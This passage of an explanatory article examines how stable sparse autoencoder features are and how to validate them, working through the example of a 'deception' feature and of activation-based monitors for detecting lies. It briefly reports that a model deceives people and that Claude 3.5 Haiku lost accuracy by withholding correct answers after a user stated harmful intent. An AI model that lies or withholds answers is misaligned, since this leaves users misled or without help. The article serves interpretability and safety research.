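Both teams found that unstable features from different runs cover overlapping subspaces, but some overlap is inevitable. In GPT-2, the unstable features had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, and two random subspaces of that size would overlap heavily. For features that leaned toward the dominant direction, Delisle and Tan compared the agreement between runs' subspaces with the level expected by chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement in GPT-2 was 0.68, only a little above the chance level of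 0.59. In Qwen it was 0.36 against a chance level of 0.04, which is much better evidence of shared structure.

### Making SAEs more stable

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the SAE's output afterward. In the models with the problem, this raised the shared portion of the top 50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Leaving features close to that direction out of the ranking worked about as well and required no retraining. Neither remedy makes much difference to the rest of the dictionary, where 44–68% of features were shared with or without the dominant direction.

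The type of sparsity has a larger effect on the dictionary as a whole. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several SAEs with 16,384 features on the same layer of GPT-2.

| SAE type | Average active features (L0) | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
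| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

The two-feature example above shows one reason the L1 penalty helps. The activities of d₁ and d₂ add up to 3.57, while a single feature along v needs an activity of only 1, so the penalty favors the single feature. TopK does not favor it as long as both d₁ and d₂ fit within its limit. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2, the shared portion of the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Sharing across the whole dictionary rose much less, from 46% to 57%.

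Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often, as ICASSO and consensus NMF do with their factors. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features. But some features became less stable during that training, so less reproducible features may help with reconstruction.

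A gain in stability can also come from having fewer features. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. The share of live features that met a strict standard of agreement across three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, the penalty left about 90% of the features dead, and one SAE kept only 1,699 of 16,384. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit came from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE of that size to check.

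### Features produced by the sparsity requirement

A flawed feature can appear in every run because the training objective favors it. Feature absorption, for example, can leave a "dog" feature that does not respond to labradors. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues first described it in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They proved that as the general feature is gradually moved into the specific one, reconstruction stays perfect and the sparsity penalty keeps falling, so the training objective favors complete absorption.

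In an example from Paulo and Belrose, a feature for words that start with L may stay inactive on "lion" because a separate feature for that word activates instead. A researcher who looked only at examples that activate the general feature would see nothing wrong, since they would all start with L. To find the error, the researcher has to look for words that start with L but don't activate the feature.

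The proof shows what the penalty favors but doesn't establish how often absorption happens. Plascencia's SAEs, trained on artificial data, never merged two features. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of absorption in theirs, although they note that the standard test was not designed for the layers they studied. They also doubt that absorption explains most of the disagreement between runs, because as activities become sparser, absorption tends to increase but runs agree more.

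An SAE can also learn wrong features because of the chosen L0, the average number of features active per input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial data from five features, of which two were active on average. An SAE with L0 set to 2 recovered them perfectly. They then started another SAE from this correct solution but set L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away. One of the five features tended to occur with the other four, and the SAE mixed some of it into its versions of those four. When the feature instead tended to be absent whenever the others were present, the SAE mixed in a negative amount. In a language model, a feature for French poetry might therefore contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

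Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average. When they allowed only five active features, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct features had 4.88. A researcher who compared SAEs by their reconstruction at a given sparsity, as most papers do, would choose the one with incorrect features. SignatureAnalyzer's close fit to simulated mutation counts was misleading in the same way.

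Setting L0 too high also produced mixed features, but many others remained correct, whereas setting it too low affected all the features. SAEs that began training with too many active features and gradually moved to the right number recovered the true features, but those that began with too few did not fully recover them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the best L0 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B is about 200, while many public SAEs use an L0 below 100. Their evidence is that the feature directions quickly became more similar to one another below about 200, as they did in the artificial data when features mixed. The features were also most accurate at about 200 on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true L0 for a language model, and the best L0 may differ between features. One of the similarity curves was also nearly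 flat over a wide range, so it could rule out very low values but not identify an exact optimum.

This advice conflicts with the search for stability, since TopK SAEs become less reproducible as k rises. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 64% of features in Pythia-70M were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. The last figure is low partly because few features remained in regular use, but even among those about 16% were stable. A researcher who chose k for stability alone would choose a low value, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect features to mix. The mixing follows the correlations in the data, which are the same in every run, so the wrong features could be reproducible.

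### Features from networks that learned nothing

SAEs can also find interpretable features in a language model that has never been trained. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Some copies kept the original embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input, and the others had random embeddings too.

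To score the features, a language model wrote an explanation of each one from examples that activated it. A language model then used only that explanation to judge whether marked tokens in other examples activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and standard measures of reconstruction were often similar too. In smaller models, features from the trained versions scored noticeably higher than those from the random ones. Scores fell to nearly chance level only in a control where each token received new random numbers every time it appeared, which left the SAE with no consistent words to detect.

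This probably happens because text already has sparse structure. Most words are rare, and a random network can pass on enough information about them for an SAE to find features that respond to particular words. These features reflect real properties of the text, and their labels may be accurate, but they are not evidence that the model learned anything. The finding about the monkey prefrontal cortex failed a similar test against surrogate recordings.

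SAEs may find more than this simple kind of structure in trained models. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they had become more abstract, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, explanations could still score well, but hardly any features were stable between runs. This is some evidence that stable features in the trained GPT-2 reflect learned structure, although it comes from a single model.

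In a related test, Korznikov and colleagues made parts of the SAE random and left the language model intact. In their first baseline, the feature directions stayed at their random initial values while the encoder learned when to activate them. In the second, the encoder's weights stayed random and the directions could change. In the third, the directions could change only if their cosine similarity to their initial values stayed at or above 0.8.

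The third baseline came close to fully trained SAEs on every test. On Gemma-2-2B it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for full training, and its explanations scored 0.88 rather than 0.90. It did as well as the trained SAE or better in a test of editing facts, such as changing the model's answer about which country Paris is in without changing its answer about which language people speak there.

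A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which makes this result less damaging to SAEs than it sounds. A direction that started at right angles to a true feature could turn until its cosine with that feature was 0.6, so the SAE could still learn a good deal. With completely fixed directions, the SAE explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57–0.62 on the editing test, compared with 0.72–0.74 after full training. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of the features had explanations that scored above 0.7.

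The fixed directions did match full training on one test, with both scoring 0.70 at one sparsity setting. The test picks the single feature that best identifies a concept such as positive sentiment. Among tens of thousands of features, some will track almost any concept by chance, just as large random gene sets predicted survival in breast cancer. Finding one good feature for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has divided the model correctly.

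Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs could recover 3,200 known features from artificial data with 100 dimensions. When every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but three other types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other types 7–9%. The rarest features in the second test occurred in about one sample in 300,000, so the SAEs unsurprisingly missed them. The first test is more worrying, because the TopK result shows that the data contained enough information to find the features. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not passing judgment on the method itself.

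### Plausible names for unstable features

Automatic explanations can make an unstable feature look like a discovery. One feature in Paulo and Belrose's first SAE received the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", with a score of 0.865. Its closest match in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. The first label may accurately describe when the feature is active, but it does not show that this model, let alone GPT-style models in general, has a dedicated unit for country names in court citations.

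On average, stable features have better explanations. Gerasimov and colleagues found that perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones. The wording also differed. Among explanations that scored above 0.7, 39% of those for unstable features mentioned a "substring", compared with 11% of those for stable features, which more often described phrases and grammatical roles. GPT-5 could sort features into the two groups with 88% accuracy from their explanations alone.

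Part of the problem is that the tests are easy. For example, Korznikov and colleagues used 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 random ones that did not. A label such as "legal language" could do well on this test even if the feature responded only to one phrase in contracts, because few random passages would contain legal language. Including passages that fit the label but do not activate the feature would expose the error.

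Accurately describing when a feature is active also does little to explain what the feature does. In Jedryszek and Crook's ordinary SAEs, the correlation between a feature's explanation score and its success at steering the model was only 0.06. Their weight penalty raised the correlation to 0.14, which was statistically significant but still small.

### The case for SAE features

The strongest evidence in favor of SAEs is that many features recur across runs and behave the same way each time. Lim and colleagues checked whether matched features from different runs were active on the same tokens. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. A direction that was nearby only by chance would be unlikely to agree so closely.

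Lim and colleagues could also predict from a single run which features would return in others, using six simple statistics such as how often and how strongly a feature was active. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The best single predictor was whether a feature had close neighbors in its own SAE. Features with close neighbors were more stable, although the researchers had expected the opposite because a crowded region might offer more ways to divide it. One possible reason is that crowded regions represent concepts so important that every run learns several features for them.

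Biologists, however, would call this kind of agreement stability rather than replication, because every run used the same model and the same text. Lim and colleagues also presented the data in the same order each time, which they say probably made the features easier to match.

Steering tests whether a feature has the predicted effect. Jedryszek and Crook added feature directions to Pythia-70M as it generated text and used another language model to judge whether the text had moved toward the labeled concept. The text did so in 6.3% of attempts with ordinary SAEs and 13.0% with the weight penalty. The second figure covers only the 185 of 300 sampled features that received a valid explanation, so the improvement applies to a selected group.

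Delisle and Tan used a more precise test, in which changing five features had to make a model switch between "is" and "are" without reacting to an irrelevant noun. When they chose from the 50 most important features in Pythia-1.4B, no attempt succeeded. When they excluded features aligned with the dominant direction, 32% did. In Gemma-2-2B, which did not have the instability problem, about 64% succeeded whichever ranking they used. So some SAE features have specific, predictable effects, but success depends heavily on the model and on how researchers choose the features.

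A feature can also be useful without being the only correct way to divide the data. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as a practical way to divide up a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. Two SAEs that divide the same plane differently could both help a researcher edit a fact or find a mistake, if the researcher tests the effect directly. Researchers still need to compare SAEs with simpler methods. Jedryszek and Crook cite a large study in which classifiers built on SAE features had no consistent advantage over good classifiers built on the raw activations.

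This defense does not apply to one of the main hopes for SAEs, which was to list all of a model's features and use the list to show, for example, that the model will never lie. Researchers learn something about a model when they find a feature that reliably changes whether it deceives people, even if the feature is missing from other runs. But the absence of such a feature from an SAE is weak evidence that the model cannot deceive, since about a third of the features in one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs were missing from all eight of the others.

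## Which validation checks carry over to interpreting AI systems, and which do not?

An SAE feature that seems to track deception could be unstable, a product of the method, a trace of a nuisance variable, or a real feature with the wrong name. Biologists developed checks for all of these errors, and researchers can apply at least eight of these checks to SAEs.

| Check | Biological case | How to do it on an SAE | What it catches | What it misses |
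|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun on new seeds and subsets | Breast cancer gene programs | Retrain from other seeds and on other samples of text | Features that depend on one run | Errors that every run repeats |
| Vary rank and sparsity | The ultraviolet signature SBS7 | Change the width and the number of active features (L0) | Merged and split features | Errors common to all the settings |
| Run the whole pipeline on null data | Depression biotypes | Shuffle the labels and repeat the search, or retrain on a model with random weights | Chance findings, and structure that comes from the text alone | Real effects with the wrong name |
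| Recover planted factors with realistic correlations | Simulated tumors with SBS1 and SBS5 | Add known features as rare and as correlated as the real ones | Factors the method cannot recover | Differences between planted and real features |
| Inspect residuals | Ancestry charts | Look for the concept in the reconstruction error | Missing factors | Wrong factors that fit well |
| Test nuisance explanations | The exocrine-like pancreatic subtype | Match examples for topic, wording and length | Wrong names | Nuisances nobody thought of |
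| Intervene, with matched controls | Gene knockouts in stem cells | Remove or add the feature, and do the same with similar features | Features with no effect of their own | The feature's exact role |
| Replicate on independent data or another model | The colorectal signature SBS_D | Use new kinds of text, then another model | Quirks of one dataset | Nuisances that the new data share |

The rest of the example is invented, but experiments on real models bear on most of its steps.

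### Repeating the search on null data

A researcher might have 1,000 transcripts from a language model, half of them labeled deceptive, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,384 features. For each feature, the researcher tests whether its average activity in a transcript correlates with the label. Even if no feature had anything to do with deception, about 16 would pass at p < 0.001 (16,384 × 0.001 = 16.4). Searching ten layers, with an SAE of the same size at each, would give about 164.

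The best of these features will have a p-value far below 0.001. If its correlation with the label is 0.14, for example, the standard formula gives a p-value just below 0.00001. But even if the features were independent of one another and unrelated to deception, the best of 16,384 would reach a correlation of 0.14 in about 13% of such studies.

Real SAE features are correlated and often zero, so this calculation is only a guide. The researcher can get a better answer by shuffling the labels and repeating the entire search, including every choice that depended on the labels, such as which layer to use. If b of B shuffled searches find a feature at least as good as the real one, then

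p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

so a p-value of 0.001 takes at least 999 shuffles. This is cheap because the activities stay the same and only the labels move. If the transcripts come in pairs, with an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question, the researcher should swap labels only within pairs.

A famous fMRI study shows what happens without such a correction. In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Analyses that were common at the time did not correct for the number of voxels tested, so some voxels seemed to respond by chance.

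*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers make similar mistakes and recommends using the same formula with randomized models as the null data. Méloux and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an early Google language model. Probes on every layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 20 copies of BERT with random weights. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

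The small number of random copies weakens the evidence from the failure on film reviews. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer would fail at the usual 0.05 threshold if even one random copy did as well. A convincing test needs many more copies, which takes a lot of compute for SAEs because each copy needs its own SAE.

Random models are still worth using in the deception example, because shuffling the labels can't expose a feature that only tracks vocabulary. If the deceptive transcripts contain the word "secret" more often, a feature for that word will score higher on the real labels than any feature found by searching with shuffled labels. An SAE trained on a random network could reveal the problem by finding the same feature.

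Researchers who want a list of relevant features, rather than the single best one, can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings in the list. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested 512 features from Pythia-70M for a relationship with the sentiment of film reviews. The study paired each feature with a "knockoff", an artificial variable with the same correlations but no information of its own about the label. A classifier could use both, and a feature counted only if its weight exceeded its knockoff's by a large enough margin. At a target rate of 10%, the method selected 129 features, and on average at most about 13 of them should be false.

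The result doesn't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The method credits a feature only for information that the other features lack, so it could reject both features in a pair that carries the same information about sentiment. The guarantee also relies on treating the features' activities as Gaussian, although they cannot be negative and are often zero. Enkhbayar considered only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, and a similar shortcut could exclude a deception feature that is rarely active.

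### Retraining the SAE

If the deception feature passes the shuffled-search check, the researcher can train new SAEs with different seeds and text samples, and repeat the search in each. Ideally, each search will pick a feature that points in the same direction and is active on the same transcripts.

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) call on researchers to report this kind of agreement routinely. They measure it by matching the features of two SAEs one to one and averaging the absolute cosine similarities of the matched pairs. On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 features scored about 0.80, while random directions matched the same way would score about 0.14. The agreement is substantial, although Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest score.

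An average similarity score can hide low scores for the features that matter. The most frequently active features had a mean similarity of 0.96, while the rarest, active on at most 2.4 of every million tokens, had a mean of 0.51. A model may produce few lies in ordinary text, so a researcher studying deception needs the score for the deception feature itself.

The score also has to be compared with chance. In a test on artificial data with eight dimensions and 16 true features, 16 random directions would score about 0.6 against them. A standard SAE with an L1 penalty scored 0.63, which is close to chance, while TopK SAEs scored 0.97.

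SAEs can recover the right features and still agree poorly between runs. When Song and colleagues planted 80 features in artificial data and trained SAEs with 160 features on it, the SAEs scored 0.95 against the planted features but only 0.77 against each other. The 80 spare features affect only the score between runs. This is one reason to plant known factors as well as rerun the training.

To check the deception claim, the researcher could plant a factor in real activations. They would choose a new direction, add it to a small share of the tokens where a fiction feature is active, and train another SAE on the result. If the SAE merges the planted factor with fiction, it could do the same to a real deception feature that often occurs in stories. Recovering the planted factor would show only that the method can find a factor of this kind.

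Changing the SAE's width and L0 tests whether the feature's name is at the right level of detail. In a larger SAE, the feature might split into one for lies to the user and another for lies told by fictional characters. As with the immune factor in tumors, both the broad feature and the narrow ones could be real. The researcher would have to test the narrow features separately before claiming that the broad one shows when the model is lying to someone.

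Two features can also point in the same direction but have different effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, examined this in the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature from the model's activations, separately removed its match from another SAE, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change.

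Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE width. At one layer, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their cosines were above 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. None passed when Li assigned the matches at random or used a second SAE with fixed random directions. These results come from images, so the shares could differ for language models, but they show that similar directions do not establish that two features do the same thing.

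Li also found a test that takes less compute, which compares what the two features add to the layer where the SAE operates. It incorrectly predicted the full test's outcome for only 23 to 34 of 2,560 pairs in each setting. Li devised this test after seeing the main results, but it also did well on new images and on a second sample of features.

### Looking for what the SAE missed and what else the feature tracks

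An SAE splits each activation into a reconstruction and a residual:

x = x̂ + e

The researcher can train a probe to detect deception from the residual e alone and test it on new transcripts. If it succeeds, the SAE's features don't contain all the information about deception. This can happen even when the SAE explains 99% of the variance, because deception may account for very little of that variance. The researcher can also check whether the residuals of deceptive transcripts tend to point in the same direction. Correlated residuals revealed a missing population in the ancestry charts in a similar way.

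Interpretability methods still generally leave some of a model's computation unexplained. Anthropic says its method for tracing a model's reasoning captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artifacts of the tools.

The researcher must next check whether "deception" is the right name for the feature. Deceptive transcripts may be longer than honest ones, contain more fiction or discuss different topics, and the feature may be responding to one of those differences. To rule this out, the researcher needs pairs of examples that differ in deception but little else. For example, a lie and an honest mistake can contain the same false sentence. If the feature is active on a truthful news report about fraud but not on a lie about the weather, it represents deception as a topic and would be a poor lie detector.

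This step matters more than a larger sample. Another 100,000 transcripts from the same source would contain the same nuisance variation, just as additional pancreatic tumor samples also contained normal pancreas tissue.

### Removing the feature

The researcher can remove the feature while the model runs and see whether the model lies less. The researcher should compare the result with the effect of removing other features of similar frequency and strength, because removing almost anything large can change what a model writes. If removing the feature reduces lying more than removing any of 99 matched features, the p-value is 1/100. The researcher should also check the model's accuracy on ordinary questions, since a model that has become incoherent or refuses to answer will also tell fewer lies.

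Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describe a similar experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question followed a statement that the user intended harm. The researchers tested several explanations and traced the effect to a feature for refusal. Suppressing that feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. This is good evidence that the feature affects whether the model gives the correct letter on these questions. A broader claim about how the model withholds information would need tests on other kinds of questions.

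Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that the effect of disabling a component doesn't reveal what that component does. In their example, temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits that the song depends on. Language models can also compensate for a missing component, by different amounts on different inputs, so a small effect doesn't prove that the component was unimportant.

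Hu and colleagues recommend stating what the component is supposed to do and testing predictions that rival explanations would not make. The deception feature might represent an intention to mislead or an instruction to play a villain. Removing it would reduce lying in role-play under either explanation, but only the first predicts that removing it would also reduce lying when the model has not been asked to play a character.

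The results permit different claims.

| Result | What the researcher may write |
|---|---|
| One of 16,384 features passes at p < 0.001 | "This feature is a candidate for further tests" |
| Searches with shuffled labels rarely do as well | "The feature is associated with the deceptive label in these transcripts" |
| An SAE trained on a random network has an equally good feature | "The association may come from wording alone" |
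| Other seeds, widths and values of L0 give a feature with the same activity | "The association does not depend on one run or setting" |
| The SAE recovers a planted factor that is equally rare and correlated | "The method can find factors like this one" |
| A probe detects deception in the residual | "The SAE misses some of the information about deception" |
| The feature is active on lies but not on honest mistakes or reports of fraud | "The feature distinguishes lies from these alternatives" |
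| Removing it reduces lying more than removing matched features | "The feature contributes to lying in the situations tested" |
| The effect recurs with new kinds of lie | "The feature contributes to several kinds of lying in this model" |
| A feature in another model has a similar effect | "At least two models have a feature like this" |

None of these results shows that the model is honest whenever the feature is inactive, because the model could lie without using that feature.

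### How AI models differ from tumors and brains

AI researchers have several advantages over biologists. They can subtract exactly what one feature adds at a layer without changing the other features' contributions there, whereas a drug or an electrical pulse affects more than its target. They can restore the model afterward and repeat the experiment under identical conditions. They can also collect almost unlimited activations and build null models that share the original's architecture.

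Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) face a harder mathematical problem than most biological factor models. Cancer researchers fit a few dozen signatures to 96 mutation classes, so once they know the signatures, the mutation counts leave only limited freedom in how active each signature is. Pythia-160M represents each token with 768 numbers, which an SAE may describe with 16,384 features. The feature activities can then change in at least 15,616 independent ways without changing the reconstruction. Only the encoder and the requirement that activities be sparse and nonnegative select one answer, so the result depends more on the method's assumptions than it does in most biological models.

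*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying the network's own neurons instead. It reports that neurons in language models are sparse, can be described concisely and behave predictably, although many researchers had considered them too complicated to interpret directly. Neurons are part of the model, so retraining a dictionary doesn't change them. Their descriptions still need testing, and a concept spread across many neurons could be hard to find.

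Replication is also harder to define for language models. Biologists can compare two gene programs entry by entry because a gene is the same gene in every patient. The 400th number in one language model has no counterpart in another, so researchers have to compare features by the text that activates them or by their effects. They also haven't agreed on what would count as a new group of patients. A new SAE tests only the dictionary, while new text tests whether the finding extends to other inputs. Even a million transcripts from one model are more like a million cells from one patient than a large clinical study. Retraining the model from another seed could show whether the feature depends on chance events in training, but the new model would share the training data. A model from another company may differ in so many ways that a failure to replicate would be hard to explain.

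AI researchers also lack the outside evidence that chemistry gave cancer researchers. A laboratory can expose cells to aristolochic acid and check whether the expected mutational signature appears. AI researchers have no equivalent exposure that causes deception in a language model, and their labels for deception usually come from people or other models that judge the text. The nearest substitute may be to train a model to lie about a chosen subject, so that the researcher knows when and why it is lying. But this model may use different features from one that started lying for other reasons.

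### Who wants these standards, and where they disagree

Méloux and colleagues call a comparison with random networks "a very low bar". They think the deeper problem is identifiability, because several incompatible explanations often fit the same evidence. For example, if two parallel pathways in a network can each produce the right answer, an explanation that includes either one alone will pass the usual tests. They ask researchers to specify which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. They also ask researchers to report how uncertain the explanation is, with large uncertainty when many explanations do equally well.

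Song and colleagues put more weight on getting the same features every time. Without this, they argue, researchers have to interpret each new SAE from scratch and cannot build on one another's studies. They accept that exploring a single SAE can be useful, but they want claims about causes or safety to be backed by measured stability. Their strongest point is that an unstable feature is a poor basis for any larger explanation. The proposal's weakness is that wrong features can also be stable, as may happen when L0 is too low.

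Hu and colleagues would sometimes draw a different conclusion from instability. They treat the choice of unit, whether a neuron, a feature or a whole subspace, as a hypothesis. If features change from run to run but the subspace they span does not, the subspace may be the better unit. They also say their principles are not "a static checklist", because researchers may need to return to an earlier step after seeing a later result. Researchers can use Li's comparison of effects to test such disagreements, since two SAEs with different features could still support the same change to the model.

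Li also fixed the main comparisons and the threshold for success before measuring the results, a practice that would help with all the checks. One comparison required matched features to pass at least 10 percentage points more often than the controls. At the most difficult layer, 11.9% of matched features passed and none of the controls did, but the uncertainty range extended down to 9.6%. Because Li had set the margin in advance, readers can see how narrow the success was.

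Other researchers doubt that recovering the true factors should be the goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks and now measures progress on specific tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and concluded that improvements in reconstruction and sparsity had taught it little about whether SAEs were useful. It had expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

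*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published the same month, defends the older goal. It argues that fully understanding a network's mechanisms makes it much easier to work out what is really happening, and that researchers are still making progress toward simple and faithful explanations.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities too. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal fewer problems. The team is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activations and is investigating why models have misbehaved.

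These two uses need different checks. A company can judge a monitor by how many lies it catches and how many false alarms it raises on new data, compared with a simpler probe. If the monitor always uses the same SAE, it may not matter that training with another seed would give different features. The company still has to check for nuisance explanations, because a monitor that actually detects fiction will miss lies in plain business email. It also has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model.

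Explaining why a model lied requires stronger evidence than detecting the lie. Investigators need to show that the feature influenced that particular answer and that its name is right. A feature could help a monitor catch nine lies out of ten and still lead investigators to the wrong explanation for all of them. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise assess an SAE's usefulness separately from whether its features have sensible descriptions and reflect how the model works.
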